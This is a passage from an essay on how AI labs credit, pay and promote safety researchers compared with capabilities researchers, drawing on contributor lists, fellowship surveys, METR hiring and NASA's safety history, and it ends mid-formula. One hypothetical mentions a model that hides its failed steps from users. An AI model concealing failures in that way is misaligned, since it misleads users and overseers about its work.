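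*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed et al., 2026), also from Google, lists contributors alphabetically. Anca Dragan, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, appears between two other contributors whose surnames begin with D, and the entry for the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, is just as plain. The list treats everyone the same, but an outsider can't tell from it how long Dragan's team worked on the model.

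*DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) groups contributors by function under the same three headings as V3, including the one for annotators. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also groups people by function and marks those who have left with a star. Daya Guo has no star on the V3.2 list but has one on the V4 list, so he kept his credit after leaving, which is valuable to someone who has just changed jobs.

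We found no contributor lists for GPT-5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, though some may exist. It is unclear whether OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names its contributors. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised the alignment section to explain the limits of its tests, and the change log attributes the revision only to "we". This is good safety work, but a researcher can't easily claim credit for it if the company is the only author.

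The table counts each person once per model. A safety heading is any heading or subheading that contains the word "safety". A lead is anyone listed as leading part of the project, and a safety lead is a lead whose role or heading mentions safety. The figures leave out executives and the heads of whole projects.

| Model | Grouping of names | Order | People under safety headings | Safety leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
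| GPT-4 (2023) | Topic, then task | Alphabetical | 49 | 7 of 76 |
| Gemini (2023) | Rank | Random | No such heading | 4 of 78 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Share of project time | Alphabetical | No such heading | No leads listed |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Topic | Alphabetical | 45 | 4 of 71 |
| o1 (2024) | Research or safety | Alphabetical | 70 | 8, with 7 leaders in research |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Function | Alphabetical | No such heading | No leads listed |
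| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | One list | Partly a word game | No such heading | No leads listed |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Function | Alphabetical | No such heading | No leads listed |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | Function | Alphabetical | No such heading | No leads listed |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | One list | Alphabetical | No such heading | No leads listed |

OpenAI's three lists gave safety staff clear public credit, and more of it over time. The other labs' lists mostly don't show who worked on safety. Capabilities staff also lose credit when a list doesn't show who did what. If OpenAI had published the o1 names without headings, a recruiter who found someone on the list would have known only that the person had about a 9% chance of being a foundational contributor.

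Labs have a reason to leave roles out of contributor lists. If a list names the lead for a model's architecture, rivals know whom to hire. Vague job titles help to avoid the same problem. The Gemini 2.5 report appeared in July 2025, a month after news of Meta's $100 million offers, though the timing may be a coincidence. Google may have left out roles simply because agreeing on fair ones for so many people would take a lot of time and probably start arguments.

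### What the counts miss

The totals in the table depend heavily on the counting rule, which includes only people listed under a heading that contains the word "safety". The 49 safety people for GPT-4 therefore exclude Shoker, who was listed for red teaming, and anyone listed only for refusals, privacy tests or the system card. Jan Leike and Ryan Lowe, the two alignment co-leads, are among the 49 because OpenAI also listed them under model safety, but they don't count as safety leads. Adding them would raise the number of safety leads from 7 to 9.

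The GPT-4o figure could be much higher too. OpenAI listed 55 people under "System Card Contributions", a separate heading near the end, and 32 of them don't appear in the safety section. Including those 32 would raise the total from 45 to 77, although some were probably lawyers or communications staff. David Robinson, who led many of OpenAI's safety reports, is one of the 55. He is listed without a role, so an outsider would not learn from the card that writing these reports was his speciality.

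OpenAI's credits list many people under several headings. For GPT-4, Heidecke is under eight, including safety evaluations, refusals and "flagship training runs". Ten of the 45 people credited for safety work on GPT-4o are also credited for its language or multimodal work. OpenAI doesn't say how anyone divided their time, so Wojciech Zaremba, who is listed as one of the research leaders for o1 and one of its four internal red teamers, may have spent a few days on one job and a year on the other.

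Half of the o1 safety leads are also listed as research contributors, so they can emphasise whichever credit better suits the safety or capabilities job they are applying for. The 17 people listed only under safety infrastructure, who presumably built and ran the systems behind the safeguards, don't have that choice.

People outside the labs get much less consistent credit. OpenAI thanked 41 outside testers of GPT-4 by name, and 97 people and three organisations for red teaming GPT-4o. On the page for o1, it thanked expert testers only as a group, so they can't use that page to prove they tested the model, though OpenAI may have named them elsewhere. OpenAI also says that taking part doesn't mean a tester endorses its plans or policies, which protects testers who want the credit but disagree with the launch.

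Contractors who rate or write answers for training mostly get no individual credit. OpenAI named the leaders of its human data work for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but its credits had no heading for the contractors. Some of this work is safety work, such as judging whether a model should refuse a request. DeepSeek does name its annotators, but doesn't specify what they annotated.

Contributor lists also depend on a release. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests, so the people who ran those tests may never appear on a list for it. Jain explained the decision publicly and was named in the news. A junior researcher who designed the decisive test would have to rely on OpenAI writing about it or a future employer believing her account.

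### Safety papers and secret methods

Contributor lists so far seem to give safety researchers less public credit than capabilities researchers. Research papers may give them more, because labs publish many safety findings under the researchers' names while keeping valuable training methods secret. A researcher who co-wrote one of the 80 safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted can show an employer the problem, the method and the result, while a colleague who made training cheaper may have only a line on a contributor list.

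Papers and model reports also differ in who gets the citations. OpenAI asks readers to cite the GPT-4 report as "OpenAI (2023)", so references name the company instead of its researchers. A safety paper by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues is cited under their names. Published papers can also make a bare contributor list more informative. The entries for Shevlane and Inan, for example, make sense only to readers who know their papers.

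The advantage is smaller where labs restrict publication. After interviewing seven current and former research scientists, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish AI research (carried by Ars Technica as *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research*, 2025). Three former researchers said the lab was most reluctant to share papers with innovations that competitors could use and papers that made Google's Gemini look worse than other models.

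Reluctance to help competitors mostly affects capabilities researchers, while reluctance to make Gemini look bad could easily affect safety researchers. Ruth, for example, discovered that a model hides failed steps from its users. Her paper gives competitors no training secrets, but it embarrasses the company unless rival models have the same flaw. She might find it easier to publish a general method for detecting hidden failures, tested on a small open model, than to report how often her employer's product hides them. She would still get a paper, but the public would learn less.

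The rules also included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also describes a need for multiple approvals. It isn't clear how often DeepMind treated safety papers as strategic.

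An embargo could be particularly bad for papers about the flaws of a current model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If a lab releasing models this quickly held back a paper for six months, the paper would be about an outdated model when it came out. A new training method might still be useful after six months, though a rival could have published it first.

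One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and the paper made its eight authors famous. If labs no longer publish work like that, capabilities researchers lose their best chance of becoming known outside the company, and safety papers may stand out more.

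The Financial Times report relied on a few people, some of whom had left DeepMind. It is more than a year and a half old, and no newer account of the lab's publication rules has turned up. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* summarises a related July 2026 report by the same newspaper. Within a year, Google had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had public results and brought a Nobel prize, but evidently this didn't guarantee that its authors could continue the same research.

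Anthropic has published much of its safety research, while French-Owen wrote that most of OpenAI's was unpublished in 2025. A safety researcher's public record may therefore depend as much on her employer as on her own results.

It also depends on what kind of safety work she does. People who study deception or interpretability can often publish papers about it. People who build filters against misuse often can't, because a detailed description would help attackers get around the filters. A contributor list with a safety heading may be the only public record of their several years' work. The move toward lists without roles would hurt this group most, since capabilities engineers whose work is equally secret can expect rival labs to be interested in anyone who helped train a top model.

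Published papers probably give some safety researchers better public credit than their capabilities colleagues have, but that doesn't necessarily make them more employable. Public credit helps an employer find and assess a researcher, while demand for what the researcher knows affects the offer. A university can judge a safety researcher by her papers, but a rival lab may still pay more for someone who knows a secret method.

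### Two conventions from science

Other fields have had to give credit for large projects too. Many scientific journals use the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles. The roles include conceptualisation, software, investigation, validation, supervision and writing, and one person can have several. Journals can also record whether someone's part in a role was leading, equal or supporting. Readers can see, for example, that one author designed a study and another checked its results.

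*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a paper about a test for AI research agents, does something similar with its own categories. It credits three people with creating the experimental design and running all the reported experiments, four with managing the overall organisation, and nine with contributing ideas, data and early experiments. It separately lists five senior people as sponsors who provided technical guidance. One of them is Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was one of the two program leads for the first Gemini model. The paper thanks the expert annotators but doesn't name them.

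CRediT would show Ruth's role but not the topic of her work. Testing whether a model deceives users and testing whether it writes good code could both count as "investigation" or "validation". A lab that wanted to make safety work visible would need to state the topic as well as the role, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Self-reported roles can also be inaccurate, and junior staff may not feel able to challenge a manager who claims too much credit.

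Particle physics takes the opposite approach. The large experiments at CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, normally list all qualified members as authors, in alphabetical order. In 2015 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors. On ATLAS, a newcomer qualifies partly by doing technical work for the whole experiment, such as improving its software or helping run the detector.

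This rule clearly benefits people whose work is hard to see. A physicist who keeps part of the detector reliable is as much an author of the discovery as one who analysed the data. By the same logic, a safety engineer who prevents failures would share fully in the credit for a model. The lists for Gemini 2.5 and Gemma 4 resemble this system, although Google may use different rules for whose names appear.

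The drawback of an author list with thousands of names is that it reveals very little about any one of them. Physicists make up for this with recommendation letters, conference talks and internal documents that other members of the collaboration can read. Many of the people who hire them have also worked on the same experiments. An AI researcher who moves to a competitor has fewer options, because her old colleagues may not be allowed to describe what she did. If labs copy the physicists' author lists without these other sources of information, everyone gets equal credit, but employers can't tell who is good at what.

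## Do ambitious researchers choose capabilities work?

Labs have many more capabilities jobs than safety jobs, so most of their ambitious researchers will work on capabilities whatever they would prefer. Ambition draws people away from safety only if, among researchers who could do either kind of work, the most able and career-minded choose capabilities more often than their colleagues do, and do so for pay, rank, credit or esteem. The claim would be false if everyone in this group avoided safety equally, or if the ambitious ones simply found capabilities research more interesting.

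### Four candidates

Economists call it sorting when people with different abilities and motives end up in different jobs. In a hypothetical example, four researchers could each do a safety or a capabilities job, and all believe in safety work, though not equally. Each has a mission value, the pay per year they would give up to do work they believe in. A and B are very able, with mission values of $400,000 and $150,000. C and D are average, with mission values of $350,000 and $50,000. Each takes the safety job if the pay cut is smaller than their mission value.

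| How much less safety pays | Join safety | Join capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | A, C | B, D |
| $100,000 | A, B, C | D |
| Nothing | A, B, C, D | Nobody |
| $500,000 for the very able, $100,000 for the average | C | A, B, D |

With a pay cut of $300,000, the safety team gets half of the candidates, but it is no weaker than the capabilities team because each gets one very able researcher and one average one. A pay gap that is the same for everyone selects for people who care more about safety, and it lowers the quality of the safety team only if the ablest people tend to care less.

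The claim depends on something like the bottom row, where capabilities work rewards talent more steeply than safety work. There are reasons to expect this. The exceptional offers of 2025 went mainly to people who build models, and promotion panels find it harder to recognise talent in safety work because the results are noisier. A researcher who is confident in her ability would then have a reason to choose capabilities work, where her talent is easier to recognise.

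Ordinary salaries probably don't matter much to this choice. In Anthropic's job adverts of January 2026, the midpoints of the salary ranges for Alignment Science and Pre-training were $55,000 apart, a gap that would put off only D. If rewards keep very able people out of safety work, they must do so mostly through equity, promotion, prestige and the chance of a huge offer.

The example also assumes that everyone with a sense of mission prefers safety work. Someone who expects faster AI progress to cure diseases may feel just as strongly about capabilities work, and would want extra pay to leave it.

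### What biologists gave up to do science

Evidence from outside AI supports the idea that researchers give up pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) studied job offers to postdoctoral biologists, some from employers that let their scientists take part in open science, for example by publishing. The best scientists tend to be offered both more money and more freedom, which hides any trade-off between the two, so he needed an unusual method to detect it.

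An invented case shows how average salaries can hide the pay researchers give up to publish. A star biologist gets three offers at $100,000 that allow publishing and one at $125,000 that doesn't. A weaker biologist gets one offer at $60,000 that allows publishing and three at $75,000 that don't. Across all eight offers, the jobs that allow publishing pay slightly more on average, $90,000 compared with $87,500. Yet each biologist would have to accept 20% less pay to publish.

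Stern therefore compared different offers to the same person and found that the more scientific jobs paid less. The result held when he left out universities, but it depended on comparing offers to the same person. In an earlier working-paper version, he estimated that firms that let scientists publish paid about 25% less on average. At a lab that pays $750,000 a year in salary and shares, a 25% discount would be about $190,000, a little more than B's mission value.

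This makes the mission values in the example plausible but doesn't confirm them. Stern's biologists wanted to do science, which is different from wanting to prevent harm. The discount people accept on a biologist's salary also may not grow in proportion when salaries are ten times higher. His figure is a market price, so some of the biologists who accepted it would have given up more.

Freedom to publish may still matter to researchers at AI labs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from the analysis company Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think that the lab's tighter publication rules may have put off research-minded staff, and 13 of the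 AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have left. But the current and former staff Nolan interviewed also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public.

If researchers want to publish, safety work has an advantage at labs that keep their training methods secret, which gives ambitious researchers a reason to choose it over capabilities work.

### Moves between labs

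The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 reported in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026) that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic's pretraining team in May 2026. He could presumably have had his pick of jobs there, and he took one in capabilities. A month later Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini, went to OpenAI. Such moves are consistent with the claim that ambitious researchers choose capabilities work, but a simpler explanation is that people carry on with what they are good at. Most famous AI researchers became famous by making models more capable, so most famous moves will involve capabilities researchers.

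The hiring data cover many more people, but none of the published figures separate safety staff from capabilities staff. In Zeki's data for 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. An older report by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) also put Anthropic first for keeping its staff. According to Fortune (2025), SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

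Anthropic's success in hiring talented people does not show that they are choosing safety work. The company trains some of the world's most capable models and had valuable shares to offer, so a recruit might join for the mission, the money or the chance to work on a better model. It is also unclear how many of the recruits work on safety.

Differences in lab size can also distort such ratios. If one lab has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of each group switch to the other lab every year, 40 people go to the smaller lab and 10 go to the larger one. The ratio is 4 to 1 in the smaller lab's favor, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) notes that Anthropic's and OpenAI's small staffs and short histories make their retention hard to judge.

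Figures from the data company People in AI suggest how rough these counts are. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), an essay on AI researchers' pay, reports that Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% in a year and that nearly three quarters of them were new. Both can be true only if about a third of the original researchers left or changed roles. That would mean five or six hires for each departure, far below Zeki's 22, although Zeki and People in AI used different periods and definitions. People in AI relies on self-reported LinkedIn data, and 宁明亮Seerning warns that the figures are good only for rough comparisons between companies.

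In the same data, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785 over twelve months, despite making the largest offers in the industry. High pay evidently attracts people but doesn't necessarily keep them. Axios reports that status, ambition and differences in ideology can matter as much as money. But it also found that some researchers want to earn as much as they can now, because they expect AI to automate more of their work and weaken their bargaining power. A pay cut now would look especially costly to them.

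Data go back further on an earlier choice, whether to work in industry. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a study of AI researchers in the United States, found that 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001, and links the field's reorganisation to rising pay and commercialisation. Industry also had the computers and the data, so this shift doesn't show how many people moved for the money.

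### Where safety fellows end up

Fellowship alumni offer a better test because they have already shown an interest in safety. The best documented fellowship is MATS, a 12-week programme that pairs fellows with experienced safety researchers, some of them at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MATS surveyed its first four groups in 2024 and received 72 replies. Of those who replied, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and only one person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

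Two more alumni gave the same answer, bringing the total to three, but they replied too late to be included in these figures. According to MATS, one of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, one did both alignment and pretraining there, and the third worked at an incubator for startups meant to improve safety. Only the first clearly moved from safety to capabilities.

These results are weaker evidence against the claim than they seem. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, so about 85 didn't reply. If a quarter of those had gone into capabilities work, the share among all alumni would have been 14%. Alumni who left the field may well have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme. MATS acknowledges this kind of bias in its 2025 survey, whose 123 respondents were mostly its engaged and successful alumni. In a recruitment notice for summer 2026, MATS says about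 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, but it gives no figure for capabilities work.

The programme also selects for commitment. One measure in the 2026 application round was an applicant's "theory of change", their account of how their work would reduce the risks of AI. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that 15.1% of the applicants in the top fifth on this measure reached the list from which the programme chose fellows, compared with 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. MATS therefore mostly admits people like A and C from the example. They stay in safety, but the claim is about people like B, who would do safety work if they had to give up less to do it and may never apply to a fellowship.

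Many able people apply to AI safety research fellowships. The main ones accept fewer than one applicant in 20, so they can hardly be a last resort for people who failed elsewhere. But the acceptance rate depends on the number of places as well as the number of applicants, and applying takes little effort. A student can apply to MATS and to a capabilities internship in the same month.

Fellows who want to work at a lab can find it hard to get in. MATS reviewed its spring 2024 extension programme and found that most of the scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, but it could not identify a clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. The group was small and its members were early in their careers, and the labs have grown a lot since then. Still, the result hardly suggests that labs were short of people willing to do safety work.

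### METR's empty posts

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that she would like to make her 35-person team many times larger and could raise the money, but could not find enough researchers. *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, retells the interview and gives the top salary as $503,000. That matches the top of the range in METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), which advertised a research post in March at $285,548 to $503,116.

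METR's president, Chris Painter, said its salaries were close to those at the labs but it offered no equity. If a lab matches METR's salary and adds $500,000 a year in shares, even A, who would give up $400,000, will choose the lab. So METR can pay very well by ordinary standards and still require a sacrifice that few people would make.

The shortage is good evidence that pay affects where safety researchers work. It is weaker evidence that they choose capabilities work, since a researcher who turns METR down to get equity could also get it in a safety job at Anthropic. METR may also need skills that few people have, however much it pays. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a critical commentary, reports that in September METR advertised a job investigating computer intrusions at $402,048 to $578,583. Investigators who understand both hacking and AI agents must be very rare.

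Some researchers accept lower pay to work on safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 and was soon to start a worse-paid safety job at METR. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he explains that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He doesn't complain about his own pay or rank. A simple count of departures from safety teams would miss that some people leave for safety jobs elsewhere, even at lower pay.

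Fellowships turn away most applicants while METR can't fill its posts, most likely because the field has many beginners and few experienced researchers. MATS had trained 446 fellows in four years, so most of its alumni haven't had time to become senior. Many experienced researchers may also have moved to capabilities work once they were valuable enough to get large offers, which would fit the claim. The surveys can't rule this out, because their respondents were early in their careers.

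Painter thought that clear regulation might persuade more lab staff to join METR. If so, some lab staff stay away partly because they are unsure whether outside testing is a secure career with real authority, and money alone wouldn't resolve those doubts.

### Citations, prizes and fame

Ambitious researchers also care about their reputation outside the lab, where safety work does quite well. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a data project at Georgetown University, found that safety papers published from 2017 to 2022 were cited about twice as often on average as AI papers in general. MATS fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations, or roughly 49 each.

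An average like this can mislead because a few famous papers attract a large share of the citations, and some of the best-known safety papers, such as the InstructGPT paper, also helped make models more useful. Safety researchers are also more likely than the average AI researcher to work at a well-known lab. It would be fairer to compare safety and capabilities papers from the same lab and year.

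Leading conferences have given prizes to safety papers too. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which tests whether debates between models help people find the right answer, won a best paper award at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, on why safety training is easy to undo, won an outstanding paper award at another leading conference in 2025. The most famous awards have gone to other kinds of research, though. The two AI-related Nobel prizes in 2024 rewarded work on neural networks and protein structure.

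Safety work can also make someone well known to the public. TIME named Beth Barnes, who runs an organisation of a few dozen people, one of the 100 most influential people in AI (*Beth Barnes*, 2026). Someone leading a team of the same size that made training cheaper would find it hard to become that prominent. But a lab's promotion panel may not share the public's opinion, and interviewees in eight studies of responsible AI said that colleagues avoided that work because it had too few resources.

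### Hiring people for the mission

In August 2026, Axios reported, citing one unnamed source, that Dario Amodei worried about recruits coming to Anthropic for the money. Many people found this funny. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* quotes replies such as "Local man discovers economy", and reports the engineer Gergely Orosz's point that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab.

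The concern still makes sense, because in the example D joins the safety team only when the pay cut disappears. When Anthropic was an unknown startup, people showed some commitment by taking a large pay cut to join it. Now that it is one of the best-paying employers in the world, joining doesn't show commitment even when the person is sincere, so Anthropic has to assess commitment in some other way.

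One way is the culture interview that every candidate goes through. A nominated employee asks about a moral dilemma the candidate has faced and about putting the mission ahead of the share price. The applicant who described the second question to Axios remembered it being about a stock crash, while others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said the company suggests the questions but doesn't fully script them. Two former employees said the interview once didn't include the second question, and anonymous posts by candidates suggest it was in use by 2025.

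The question probably doesn't reveal much about motives. One candidate wrote that they had honestly said they would be unhappy if the stock became worthless, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. Someone less honest could easily have given a better answer. Some candidates for AI jobs pay thousands of dollars for coaching, so the expected answer is unlikely to stay secret. The question may still discourage a few people who find it irritating or who only want the money.

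Even a perfect test of motives would not settle which team a committed recruit should join. Anthropic argues that a safety-minded company should build frontier models itself, so a researcher can believe in the mission and work on pretraining. She values the mission as part of working for the company, whatever her team does, so it benefits the capabilities teams as much as the safety teams. This may be why two MATS alumni were working on pretraining there. Mission-led hiring could bring thoughtful people into a lab without bringing any more of them into safety work.

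Concern about AI is common among lab staff. In July 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than people could control it. The reports don't break the signatories down by team, but many of them probably worked on capabilities. Indifference to the risks can't explain why those people chose their jobs.

### Other explanations

The number of vacancies is the simplest one. Suppose the pay is equal and all four candidates want the safety job, but the lab has one safety opening and three in capabilities. Three of them will end up in capabilities, possibly including A and B. An outsider who counted the researchers in each area would see the same pattern as in the bottom row of the table, although rewards didn't cause it.

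Skills also affect which work researchers choose. Keeping a training run going on tens of thousands of chips takes different skills from designing a test for deception, and a researcher who has spent ten years on one may be a beginner at the other. Young researchers can switch more easily, so the claim that ambitious researchers choose capabilities work is more plausible for them than for someone like Karpathy.

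Other researchers doubt that safety work helps, some because they think the risks are exaggerated and others because they think the problem is too hard for current methods. Doubt lowers a person's mission value. If B comes to believe that his work has only an even chance of making any difference, he may be willing to give up $75,000 instead of $150,000, and a $100,000 pay cut is then enough to turn him away from safety work. The rewards and the doubt both contribute to his decision, so there is no clear answer to which of them caused it.

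Some people take capabilities jobs to prepare for safety work. Career advisers who worry about AI risk have described frontier labs as among the best places to gain skills, contacts and an impressive credential, though they also warn against work whose main effect is to speed AI up. Someone who takes a capabilities job for these benefits may plan to move to safety after a few years, but she may get used to the money or find that she would lose valuable shares by leaving.

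These explanations predict different things, as the table shows.

| Explanation | What researchers would find if it were important |
|---|---|
| Better rewards in capabilities | Able staff ask to transfer to safety soon after a lab improves safety pay or promotion |
| Few safety vacancies | Strong applicants whom safety teams reject take capabilities jobs instead |
| Different skills | Capabilities staff who apply for safety jobs mostly fail the technical interviews |
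| Doubt about safety work | With equal offers from both teams, people who expect safety research to work choose it and sceptics don't |
| Experience first | Many people who start in capabilities move to safety within a few years |

Stern's method would work well here. A researcher could survey people who had offers for both a safety job and a capabilities job in the same hiring season, and record the level, salary and equity of each offer and which one they accepted. Anyone who chose the safety job when the capabilities job paid $200,000 more would value the mission at $200,000 or more. With enough responses, the researcher could tell whether the ablest people are less willing to accept a pay cut or face a bigger one. Those two findings would call for different remedies, since a lab can change its offers more easily than its recruits' values.

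MATS has some of the data needed to answer this question. For one track in 2026, it scored each applicant, with half the weight on research skills and 35% on engineering and mathematics. In 2029, it could check where the highest scorers are working and compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. The two groups would be almost equally able and equally interested in safety. If many of those who missed out were working on capabilities and few of those who won a place were, a shortage of places would explain why people work on capabilities better than ambition does.

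## What standing do safety engineers have in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power?

Aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power have employed safety specialists alongside design engineers for decades. Accident inquiries in these industries have documented the specialists' rank, funding and influence in far more detail than anyone has documented them at AI labs. The fullest record comes from NASA, the US space agency, where the standing of safety staff rose after fatal accidents in 1967 and 1986 and fell again each time.

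After three astronauts died in a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule in 1967, Congress ordered NASA to set up separate safety offices, and the agency hired Jerome Lederer, a pioneer in the field, to build a safety programme. Apollo-era engineers argued vigorously about risks and expected one another to speak up. But many NASA employees resented the outside oversight that followed the fire. In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld wonder whether the agency's engineers ever fully accepted the new safety specialists.

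### Challenger and the silent safety staff

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, after hot gas leaked through a joint in a booster rocket. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, titled a chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". After many hours of testimony, the commissioners had realised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the night before the launch, when managers and engineers discussed whether to go ahead. The team that made key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

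NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of their time on these matters for the shuttle and another spent 10%, so headquarters had the equivalent of about a third of a full-time employee working on them. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware, so a safety engineer who found a design fault was criticising work overseen by her boss's boss.

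After the shuttle's first four flights, NASA declared it operational and cut back its safety work, apparently because managers thought that routine flights needed less checking. The safety staff at the Marshall Space Flight Center shrank while the number of flights grew. A crew safety panel that had met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 ceased to exist after its chairman retired and NASA merged it with another group.

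In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found only one problem with the rubber seals in the main booster joints, but from the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had one. No one did the trend analysis that the safety organisation existed to do. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's head of reliability and quality, told the commission that once somebody assembled the figures properly, "the data just jumps off the page at you".

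Safety staff also made mistakes that higher rank wouldn't have prevented. In 1983 the safety director at the Johnson Space Center proposed changing the reporting rules, which he later said was an attempt to streamline them. As a result, the other centres no longer had to report flight safety problems to the shuttle programme's central managers. The commission found it hard to understand why he had proposed the change.

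### How the reforms came undone

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, led by an official who reported to the head of the agency. NASA created the office within months. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its leader did not get direct authority, and safety staff at NASA's centres still depended on other programmes for money. Congress's auditors warned in 1990 that NASA's safety organisation was neither independent nor effective, and recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced.

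Some people thought NASA had overreacted to the Challenger accident and built a bloated safety bureaucracy. The 1995 Kraft report called the shuttle about as safe as current technology allowed and recommended reducing its safety and quality work. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld recount that the report dismissed people who raised concerns as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". NASA then handed much of the responsibility for shuttle safety to a contractor and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half.

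In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after foam had hit its wing during launch. The investigating board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, but safety staff had attended the relevant meetings and hardly challenged anyone. The board concluded that "careers in safety have lost organizational prestige".

The board attributed much of this weakness to how safety work was funded. Each NASA centre had a safety office, and the shuttle programme "bought" as much of the office's staff time as it wanted. The safety specialists' livelihoods therefore depended on the people they were supposed to check. The shuttle's programme manager, who was responsible for its overall safety, had only one person on his safety staff. At Johnson, a single official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety, so he was expected to assess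 his own activities independently. In meetings, a safety engineer who disagreed with the programme usually faced people with more information and more analysts.

A safety group can lose its authority without being abolished, as one NASA review panel did. When NASA set up the panel in 1981, its chair and members came from the safety organisations. The shuttle programme first asked to send advisers. A few years later its representatives became members, and eventually they took leading roles. By 2000 they outnumbered the safety engineers, one of them chaired the panel, and the programme office was responsible for it. An uproar stopped a proposal to take away the safety engineers' votes.

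The board had no figures on pay or promotion, so its remark about prestige is a judgement. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld support it from their own experience at NASA and conversations with current and former safety engineers there. They write that NASA had placed safety engineering inside quality assurance, often one of the less prestigious groups in engineering, and that colleagues often stigmatised or ignored safety engineers and sometimes ostracised them. Their account is informed, but a survey might have found more variation between NASA's centres.

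### A model of prestige, talent and influence

The Columbia board wanted NASA to take control of technical requirements away from programme managers, who have to worry about cost and schedule. NASA responded by setting up an Independent Technical Authority. The chief engineer gave senior engineers, called warrant holders, the power to set technical requirements for a system, such as the shuttle, and to approve any changes. Warrant holders had their own budgets and chain of management. Other engineers, called trusted agents, helped them while continuing to work on projects.

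NASA asked a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to assess the plan's risks. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the group's computer model of the shuttle programme. The model had nine linked parts, including safety staffing, launch rate, managers' perception of success and the new authority. The authority's part included its prestige, power, workload and ability to attract highly skilled and respected engineers.

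These variables reinforce each other. Engineers know which assignments their colleagues consider important, so an influential authority attracts the best people. Their better analyses get more notice from managers, which makes the authority more influential. But if managers ignore the authority, the best engineers avoid it, its analyses get worse, and managers have a better reason to ignore it.

A much simpler invented example shows why such a loop has a tipping point. Let a safety office's standing be a number s between 0 and 1, and suppose that next year's standing is

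3s² − 2s³.

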